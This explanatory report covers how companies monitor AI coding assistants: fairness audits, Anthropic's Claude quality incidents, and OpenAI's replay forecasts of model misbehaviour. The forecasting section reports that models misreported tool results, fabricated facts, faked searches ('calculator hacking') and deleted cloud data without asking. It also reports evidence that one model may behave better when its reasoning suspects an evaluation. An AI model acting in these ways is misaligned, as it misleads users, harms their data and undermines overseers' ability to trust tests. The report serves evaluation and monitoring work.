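Comparing groups by their complaints can mislead, even if it seems easier than other methods, because groups may differ in how often they notice and report faults. Suppose most programmers give a thumbs down to 1.2% of the faulty suggestions they receive. With a 5% fault rate, that is 6 complaints per 10,000 suggestions. Suppose programmers who write in Hindi have a 7% fault rate but complain about only 0.6% of faults, perhaps because the feedback form is in English. They will make about 4 complaints per 10,000 suggestions, so the tool will appear to work better for them despite its higher fault rate.

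Complaint counts can also suggest a gap that doesn't exist. If the group's fault rate were 5%, like everyone else's, but its members reported faults twice as often, they would make 12 complaints per 10,000, double the rate of other users.

### Paired tests

A company can avoid relying on proxies or complaints by writing the requests itself. In a paired test, it sends the same request twice and changes only a detail that suggests a group, such as a name, a dialect or the language. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) describes a version that changes the user name a chatbot has stored and collects several responses to each prompt to allow for random variation.

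Gupta and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,055 programming problems, each in 19 versions. One version had a neutral prompt, and the other 18 described the developer the model was assisting. Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems with the neutral prompt and an average of 66.0% with the others. After correction for multiple comparisons, the result was significantly lower for only one description, an Indian non-binary junior developer, at 64.0%.

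Both prompts contained the same problems, so the comparison depends only on those Gemini solved with one prompt but not the other. It solved 78 problems only with the neutral prompt and 40 only with the description. If the description made no difference, each of these 118 problems would be equally likely to be in either group, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries. Using the same problems for both prompts also reduces the number needed. With this much disagreement between the prompts, about 2,200 problems would be enough to detect a 2-point difference, while two separate sets would need about 8,700 each.

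This is still fairly weak evidence that Gemini helps some developers less. All 18 comparisons used the same set of neutral answers, so if Gemini happened to do well on that run, every description would look worse. The researchers had also tried five ways of describing the developer and chosen the one that made the model mention the person's background most. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, all 18 descriptions scored higher than the neutral prompt. But the neutral prompt lost 275 answers because they ran past the length limit, while the others lost about 203 on average, which could explain much of the difference.

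Even for one model, the measures gave conflicting results. Compared with the neutral prompt, Gemini's code scored lower on a maintainability index for all 18 descriptions, but significantly higher on a coding style check for 7 of them. Part of the drop in maintainability may come from the index itself, because comments in Spanish or Portuguese can add lines without making the code worse.

Changing the language of a request can have much larger effects. In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026) had native speakers correct translations of 460 coding tasks into four languages, then ran each version ten times. The table shows how often the generated code passed its tests.

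| Model and programming language | English | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Java | 37.1% | 17.9% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Python | 25.1% | 25.3% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, Java | 32.8% | 33.6% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, Python | 23.4% | 22.4% | 30.0% |

These are old models, but the pattern is useful for deciding what to test. Claude's large gap for Hindi appeared only in Java, so a test in Python would have missed it. The gap didn't appear in GPT-4o mini, so a company that changes models could introduce or remove such a gap without knowing it. English didn't always have the best results.

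In *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026) compared prompts in English, Japanese and Chinese on three sets of problems. The gap between the best and worst language ranged from 2.7 to 15.6 points for the models they classed as closed, and from 3.6 to 6.6 for open ones. The best language was often one in which the problems had originally appeared, perhaps because the models had seen those versions in training. If so, part of the gap would disappear on a company's own private code. Translating requests automatically isn't a reliable remedy. Translating problems from the contest site AtCoder into English raised the open models' median score by 3.2 points but lowered the closed models' by 5.3.

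Websites can all work perfectly and still differ between groups of users, and a fault rate would not show those differences. For *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) generated 800 websites with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 for 20 invented users who differed only in name and age. In a sample of 120 personal websites, only women's websites used pink or purple, and only older users' websites had photo galleries. The models more often listed "web development" as a skill for young men and "web design" for young women. DeepSeek's online shops for men averaged 5.5 files, compared with 4.3 for women.

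Users are unlikely to report such differences, because they don't see what other people get. Entezami and Endres also watched 20 people build a website with their own ChatGPT accounts. Thirteen said that ChatGPT had personalised its responses, and all of them gave examples of personalised content. Nobody mentioned the design or code structure. Participants liked personalisation when it saved them work and disliked it when it drew on irrelevant information, so whether it is helpful or unfair is partly a matter of judgement.

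A paired test can also find no difference when one group gets worse results. Suppose the gap between 7% and 5% arises only because 30% of Hindi requests concern Rust, where the assistant makes more mistakes, compared with 10% of other requests. Translating a request from English to Hindi wouldn't change its result, yet programmers who write in Hindi would still get more faulty code. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* similarly acknowledges that tests that change only the name miss differences in what groups write about and how they write. Paired tests show whether the assistant responds differently to the same request, so a company also needs samples of real traffic to find out who gets worse results.

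### Auditing by betting

A company that compares real traffic every month faces the usual problem of repeated tests. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve it with the kind of imaginary bets described in the last section. At each step, reviewers check one suggestion from each group. Let $z_H$ be 1 if the suggestion for a Hindi request is faulty and 0 if it isn't, and let $z_O$ be the same for another request. Each pair then multiplies the wealth by

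$$1 + \lambda\,(z_H - z_O)$$

With $\lambda = 0.18$, a fault only in the Hindi suggestion multiplies the wealth by 1.18, and a fault only in the other suggestion multiplies it by 0.82. If both are faulty or both are good, the wealth stays the same. The method chooses $\lambda$ before each pair using earlier results, and $\lambda$ can be negative, so the company doesn't need to know in advance which group is worse off.

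As before, if the two fault rates are always equal, an alarm set at a wealth of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off. Because the method compares the groups with each other, it can find a gap that has existed since launch. For fault rates of 7% and 5%, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 1,700 pairs if $\lambda$ had the best value from the start. In practice it takes longer, because the method has to estimate that value as it goes.

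Chugg and colleagues prove that any lasting gap eventually causes an alarm. If the gap is $\Delta$ and the permitted chance of a false alarm is $\alpha$, the expected number of pairs is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{1}{\Delta^2\alpha}$$

A gap half as large therefore takes roughly four times as long to detect. If the company decides to tolerate small gaps, the wait depends in the same way on how far the real gap exceeds the tolerance. If the company compared each of 18 groups with the rest, it would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 360 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, which would roughly double the wait.

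The guarantee against false alarms also holds when the requests or the model change, as long as the groups' rates stay equal to each other at every step. A brief gap may go unnoticed. In experiments on loan, census and insurance data, the bets usually raised an alarm sooner than conventional tests run on successive batches and corrected for repeated testing. Without that correction, the conventional tests were occasionally faster, but they produced far more false alarms than they should have.

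The audit doesn't require a simple random sample. If the company deliberately reviews more Rust code, it can weight the results to match real traffic, though large weights slow the audit down. If it has to estimate the weights, it needs to know how wrong they could be. The company needs to know each suggestion's group to compare refusal rates, and it also needs a trustworthy verdict on each suggestion to compare fault rates. If it has guessed the groups from names, the guarantee applies to the guessed groups, which can have different fault rates even when the real groups have equal ones.

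## Why did monitoring miss faults in Claude in 2025 and 2026?

A fault can also affect one group of requests, such as those that reach one type of server or resume an old conversation, no matter who sends them. Faults like these degraded Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025 and its coding assistant, Claude Code, in March and April 2026. Both times, users complained for weeks before the company found all the causes.

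### Three bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the machines and software that run Claude.

| Bug | Began | Fixed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | 4 September | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious syntax errors in code |
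| Faulty word selection | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word |

The misrouting initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The share was lower on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

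Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. On 9 September, five weeks after the first bug began, Anthropic gave the dates of two bugs in *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in its public incident log.

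The company reacted faster to one symptom, and by 28 August it had rolled back an update that had made Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison called this notable because complaints about model quality often turn out to be unfounded. The dates match those of the corrupted output in the table, which continued in Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

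Outright failures are much easier to notice than worse answers, because software can count failed requests, while a worse answer arrives in the same way as a good one. Requests to Opus 4.5 began to fail at 10:41 UTC on 1 February 2026, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) announced the problem at 10:54.

### How a small fault disappears in the average

Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose that 0.8% of the invented coding assistant's requests go to the wrong servers, and that the fault rate for those requests rises from 5% to 25%. The overall fault rate then rises by

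$$0.008 \times (25 - 5) = 0.16 \text{ percentage points}$$

to 5.16%, which means 1,600 extra faulty suggestions a month. By the earlier formula for comparing two periods, detecting this rise takes about 295,000 reviews in each period, a month's work for 295 people. If the company knows which requests to compare, about 50 reviews from the wrong servers and 50 from the others are enough. One reviewer could do that in two or three days.

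An AI grader could judge all one million suggestions. The grader in the earlier examples would flag about 0.12 percentage points more of them than before, a rise too large to attribute to chance. But the same rise could occur if the grader's specificity fell from 97% to 96.87%, or if Rust's share of requests grew from 10% to 11.6%.

User ratings would hardly change. With the rating habits in the earlier example, the misrouting would add 19 thumbs down to the usual 600, which is within normal chance variation.

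The same ratings would reveal the fault if the company recorded which type of server handled each request. The wrong servers handle 8,000 suggestions a month, which would normally receive about 5 thumbs down but receive 24 with the fault. Chance would produce such a jump less than once in a billion months, so it would stand out even if the company compared thousands of groups of requests. Nobody would have to read a customer's code. Anthropic admits that in 2025 it had no clear way to connect users' reports to its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it didn't immediately link them to that day's load-balancing change.

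### How a small share of requests reaches many users

If each of a user's 50 requests has an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{50} \approx 33\%$$

This is close to Anthropic's figure of 30%, but only by coincidence, because the real routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Suppose the 50 requests come in five conversations of ten, and each conversation stays on one server. Only about 4% of users would then encounter the fault, but it would affect about ten requests for each of them instead of one. The real figure probably reached 30% because it covers weeks of use, including the days after 29 August, when the misrouted share was much higher.

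Sticky routing also made the complaints confusing, because some users got worse responses for a whole conversation while others using the same model saw nothing wrong.

### Benchmarks, trial releases and private logs

Before the incident, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and engineers' spot checks. It says these evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a coding agent makes a syntax error but corrects it after running the program, the finished code still passes a test. The user still has to wait for the repair, and a user who asked only for a few lines to paste gets code with the error in it.

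A benchmark also can't detect that live traffic is going to the wrong server if the benchmark itself runs on a correctly configured one. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and it gives the misrouting as an example of what they should catch.

The word-selection bug was difficult to reproduce, even for engineers who were looking for it. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word and chooses among the most likely ones. To find those quickly, some of Anthropic's servers used an approximate method that occasionally gave completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem, which also hid this bug. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying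 cause. Whether the bug appeared then depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so a passed test was weak evidence that the system was working correctly.

Anthropic also releases changes to small groups first, which engineers call a canary release. Its report doesn't give the size of these trials, but the coding assistant example shows why they can fail. If 1% of the assistant's traffic uses a new version for a day, the trial covers about 330 suggestions. A fault like the misrouting would affect two or three of them and cause, on average, half an extra faulty suggestion. A small trial protects most users from a change that breaks everything, but it can't detect a fault this rare. It can also miss a harmful interaction between a change and an existing bug. The routine load-balancing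 change of 29 August did so much damage because the routing bug was already there.

Reading the affected conversations would have helped, but Anthropic's privacy controls limit how and when its engineers can see them, particularly if the user hasn't submitted them as feedback. Engineers therefore mostly see the cases that users choose to report, which, like ratings, are a self-selected sample. Anthropic says it will build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

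### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the second incident to three changes in the software around the model, not to the servers. The changes didn't affect the API, so testing the model through the API with fixed prompts would have found nothing wrong.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests did detect slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but they also showed much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company judged the trade-off worthwhile. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, defended the setting on the forum Hacker News as a "sweet spot" for most users.

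The mistake was therefore more in judgement than in measurement, although the average may have understated the harm to some users. If 10% of tasks are hard and success on those falls from 60% to 40%, overall success falls by only 2 points, but a programmer who does only hard tasks loses a third of their successes. Users could choose high effort themselves, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April, after users said they would rather start with the more capable setting and lower it for simple tasks.

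On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make old sessions resume faster. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it did so at every later turn in that session. The model kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

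The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to detect. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They then needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

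Resumed sessions are normal for some customers, although Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time in them than in new ones. A set of tests that always starts a new session would not cover resumed sessions, however many tests it included.

The bug's deletions also stopped Claude Code from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. Counting how often resumed sessions reprocessed old text might have exposed the bug without anyone judging the answers.

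The third change came on 16 April, with the release of Opus 4.7. To make the model less wordy, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the standing instructions to see what each line did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

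A drop of 3% is easy to miss. If it means a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, detecting it reliably would take two separate sets of about 3,750 tasks each. Running the same tasks with and without the instruction would reduce this to about 800 tasks, if the results differed on 9% of them. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error. Someone who runs many evaluations should also expect a few drops by chance, though chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in two models.

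### What users saw and what they could prove

The three changes affected different users on different dates. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but again found them hard to distinguish from normal variation. Neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems at first. It published its diagnosis on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change.

Meanwhile, one customer had done her own monitoring. In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, the journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026) describes an analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. It covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening a file), according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. The analysis found that Claude had previously read several files before making a change but now edited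 with less preparation, and that its reasoning had become shorter.

Cherny replied that Claude Code had stopped displaying the model's reasoning, so saved sessions could lack it even if the model had reasoned as usual. That is a good objection to Laurenzo's figures on reasoning, but it doesn't explain why Claude read fewer files. His reply didn't mention the deletion bug. Laurenzo had noticed a real decline but couldn't identify all its causes, and Anthropic, which knew what it had changed, was too confident that the changes were harmless.

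Other outside figures are harder to use. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the security company TrustedSec, which measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code by tracking defects, security issues and completed tasks. This drop can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 3%, which concerns one instruction and one evaluation. The article also cites Veracode, another security company, which found vulnerabilities in 52% of Opus 4.7's coding tasks, 51% of Opus 4.1's and 50% of Sonnet 4.5's. Those figures compare different models and are nearly equal, so they are little evidence of whether Claude Code got worse in March.

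User reports nevertheless led to the diagnosis both times, just as complaints about GPT-4o had helped expose its flattery after launch. In 2025, reports from Claude users prompted the investigation, helped isolate the bugs, and alerted Anthropic to the problem with Opus 3. In 2026, the company credited people who had used its feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. A reproducible example avoids the dilution problem because it leads engineers to the affected slice.

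Users also complain when nothing has changed. In a Hacker News discussion copied by the site frontpage, someone who runs a product based on a language model wrote that heavy users always say it is getting worse, even when every available statistic shows otherwise. After a fix was announced but before it went live, users even praised this person for restoring the product's performance. This is one anonymous account, but it illustrates why a company might hesitate to act on early complaints.

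Feedback also depends on someone watching the tool work. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who pointed out that a programmer notices a drop in quality while using the tool, but in an automated process the drop may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

### Did Anthropic's changes work?

After the 2025 incident, Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones, as well as the continuous checks on production systems. It also added tests for unexpected characters. After the 2026 incident, it promised to

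- have more employees use exactly the same version of Claude Code as customers,
- run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the standing instructions, and test the effect of each line,
- introduce changes that might reduce intelligence gradually, with a longer trial period,
- improve its automated code reviewer and give it access to more of the surrounding code.

The evidence since then is mixed. In January 2026, a fault in the software around the model lasted only two days, from the 26th to the 28th. Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, announced the repair in the discussion copied by frontpage. He said the team tested for such declines, but the software was hard to evaluate because people use it for so many kinds of task. The team had added tests to catch that fault. The first of the three harmful changes came five weeks later, and all three differed from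 the January fault.

That discussion began with an outside tracker that ran 50 programming tasks through Claude Code once a day and reported a drop of about 4% over a month. A co-creator of the SWE-bench benchmark replied that 50 tasks were too few, and that he would run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error for one day is about 14 percentage points. With 3,000 runs, it would fall to about 2 points, but the test would cost much more.

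Anthropic says that during the spring incident it could immediately confirm that the API and the serving system were unaffected, whereas in 2025 it had needed weeks to find the faults there. This is encouraging and may reflect better checks on production systems, but the company doesn't explain how it confirmed that they were unaffected.

Anthropic also tested its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the deletion bug. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7, but not when it used Opus 4.6. The test covered a single bug that Anthropic already knew about, and it doesn't show how often the reviewer would wrongly flag sound code.

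In July 2026, Thariq apologised for another unpopular change to Claude Code. He had wanted to stop its questions to users from holding up long jobs. Feedback inside the company had been good, but some users relied on those questions as a safety check. He conceded that the change should have been opt-in and included in the public list of updates. Employees' reactions had again been a poor guide to customers', although the problem this time was not a fall in code quality.

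By October, Claude was writing roughly 90% of Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One proposed change had gone through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and the team said it still lacked one of the controls it wanted. More rounds may catch more bugs, but the number of rounds doesn't show how many bugs remain. A few months without a jump in complaints wouldn't show that either, since the 2025 misrouting went on for 24 days before complaints jumped.

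## How well do past measurements predict later behaviour?

Monitoring measures what a tool has already done, but a company also wants to know how the tool will behave next, particularly before replacing its model. OpenAI used old ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then measured those rates after release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For the one release whose outcomes the researchers hadn't yet seen, the forecasts as a whole were no more accurate than assuming the rates would stay the same.

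### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described the method, which has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of known ones.
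4. Fix the instructions for the AI graders, have them label every reply, and record how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. They made the forecasts for the first three releases in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release and revised them on 20 April, after improving the simulation. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

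The sample left out business customers, the API, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, employees, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Much professional programming happens in those settings, so the main results are only indirect evidence about coding assistants.

### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a collection of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. If a new model does worse on these prompts than the old one, that suggests the rate will rise in ordinary use. Both methods applied in 13 cases where a rate changed at least 1.5-fold, counting each category in each release separately. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses were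 ties, because no model had produced extremist content in response to them. When smaller changes were included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
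| Assisting violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast is impressive because nobody could have made it from GPT-5.2's record. The last forecast is the largest miss, off by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser to do sums but behaves as if it had run a search.

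The researchers judged all 20 forecasts together using a score they had registered, based on how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were right. They compared this with the score for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The simulation did better in 11 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so there was no evidence that it beat the assumption of no change. Its success on misreported tool results and failure on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. The April forecasts had at first looked better (p = 0.20), but the researchers then found that they had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which had made the assumption of no change look worse than it was.

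The simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in all of those categories. A company doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much. It has only the forecasts, and eight of those differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5-fold. In three of the eight (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the rate then moved in the opposite direction to the forecast.

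Comparing two simulations can avoid some of these mistakes. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0, so comparing that with GPT-5.4's simulated rate gives a forecast that harassment will fall by about a third. Comparing the two simulated rates gives a forecast of almost no change, which is much closer to the actual rise to 63.4. OpenAI now reports its forecasts by comparing simulated rates.

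### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real service or because users start asking for different things. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Since the messages came from the model's actual users, any large gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. They found that flaws in the simulation caused most of the biggest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

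The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software generating the replies differed from the live version, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tool results are harder to recreate, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) treats the finding as good news, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. That seems right for small steps from one GPT-5 release to the next, but the researchers warn against assuming the same for a model with major new abilities. A replay also depends on the accuracy of its graders and, like the samples discussed earlier, misses rare faults.

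### Changes within a single release

Assuming that nothing will change also has a weakness. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates and found that in a typical category, the rate varied more within one release than between adjacent releases. A new release made the bigger difference only in the most changeable categories.

This doesn't prove that users' requests changed that much. OpenAI revised the standing instructions and made other adjustments during each release, so the product changed under the same model name. If a company rewrites its coding assistant's standing instructions halfway through a release, the fault rate from the first half describes only the earlier version. Chance probably contributed too. The study had about 200,000 conversations from seven weeks of GPT-5.2. In a sample that size, a misbehaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would turn up about three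 times a week, but could easily turn up once or five times.

The researchers drew old conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use. They now think conversations from the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. With these, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, only a little better than chance.

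Those averages understate the errors for behaviour that matters in programming tools. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked separately at six categories that mostly concern agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. The errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, few of which resemble a coding agent's work.

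### Later forecasts, including coding agents

OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 and warned that both traffic and its own processing drift over time. OpenAI says that by the time it released GPT-5.6, it had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with what had happened. It did replay GPT-5.5's conversations, and the typical error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. But this tests only the simulation, because the users' messages were already known. To check a forecast, a company has to keep the old measuring procedure running after it has built a better one.

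For coding agents, another model imitates the tools, with access to a copy of the code as it was at the time. A simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw an increase close to the predicted size in real internal use, which is some evidence that the method works for agents too.

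OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Graders flagged 34 of Astra's replies as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Differences between the models may explain part of this gap. But if a model behaves better when its reasoning identifies a possible test, a low rate of misalignment in simulation may not carry over to real use. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

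### Users adapt to the tool

A replay reruns users' past requests, but people change what they ask for once they learn what a tool can do. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) measured this by running prompts written for two image generators, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, on both models. Rewritten prompts accounted for a substantial share of the improvement that DALL-E 3 users got. The same prompts made no difference on DALL-E 2, so nobody could have measured their benefit before DALL-E 3 existed.

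Better models can therefore have worse fault rates. Suppose a new version of the coding assistant lowers the fault rate from 4% to 3% for Python and from 14% to 10% for Rust. Replaying last month's requests, of which 10% concern Rust, gives a forecast of

$$0.9 \times 3\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 3.7\%$$

Programmers then discover that the assistant has become useful for Rust, and Rust's share of requests rises to 40%. The actual fault rate is 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.8%, higher than the old model's 5%, even though the new model is better at both languages. The forecast was correct for last month's requests.

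Researchers study such effects under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that a company encounters after it deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. If $\ell$ is 1 for a faulty output and 0 for a good one, a replay estimates the first of these quantities, while the company will experience the second:

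$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{old}})}\big[\ell(x;\theta_{\text{new}})\big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{new}})}\big[\ell(x;\theta_{\text{new}})\big]$$

On a dashboard, the difference looks like ordinary input drift, but here the tool itself causes the drift.

A company can also improve its figures by changing how its users behave. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, where a model gets better at finding patterns, from steering, where its predictions change people's behaviour. If programmers give up on Rust and its share falls from 10% to 2%, the original assistant's fault rate falls from 5% to 4.2%, even though the tool has not improved.

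Companies often respond to such changes by retraining. *Performative Prediction* (2020) describes an equilibrium in which the model is the best one for the data that its own use produces. Past measurements would then be a better guide, since retraining would no longer change the model, but the tool might still not be good. For example, everyone except Python programmers could have stopped using it. If the company trains the model on user ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the training may also change what a good rating means.

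### Predictions that make themselves true

A tool sometimes changes the right answers as well as the requests it receives. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes the reverse, where a more optimistic model leads to cheaper loans and some people who looked risky manage to repay. The bank can't learn this from its records in advance, because they contain only outcomes under the old interest rates.

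Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A model predicts that patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant have a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves a scarce life-support machine for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't get it, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the prediction falls to 0%. The model looks accurate when checked against the hospital's records, even if the machine would have saved some of those patients.

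Something similar can happen to code. Suppose the company marks a suggestion as correct if it matches how a customer's project already does the same job. If the assistant keeps suggesting an outdated function and programmers keep accepting it, that function becomes the project's usual choice. The measured fault rate then falls as programmers add more outdated code.

### Repairs that hide faults

People also correct a tool's mistakes before those mistakes do any harm. Suppose the coding assistant's customers review its suggestions and catch 80% of the 50,000 faulty ones each month, so 10,000 faults reach finished products. An update then doubles the fault rate to 10%, or 100,000 faulty suggestions a month, but the reviewers have become more suspicious and catch 90% of them, so 10,000 still reach products. A company that counts only failures in finished products sees no change. If customers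 stopped reviewing because of this steady record, all 100,000 faults a month would get through.

Repairs can also make a good tool look bad. For example, the tool from earlier sections that marks code changes "defective" or "clean" might check 100,000 changes, 10,000 of them defective. It flags 6,800 of the defective changes and 1,800 clean ones. Programmers repair 90% of the flagged defects before release, so only 680 of the 8,600 flagged changes fail later. The 3,200 defective changes that the tool missed also fail.

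| | True figure | Judged by later failures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are right | 79% | 8% |
| Share of defects that the tool flags | 68% | 18% |

Balcarcel and colleagues describe such a model as a victim of its own success, because it appears less accurate the more effectively people act on its warnings. Retraining makes this worse. Flagged changes rarely fail in these records, so a new model would learn to stop flagging them. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updates to clinical models can remove useful signals in this way.

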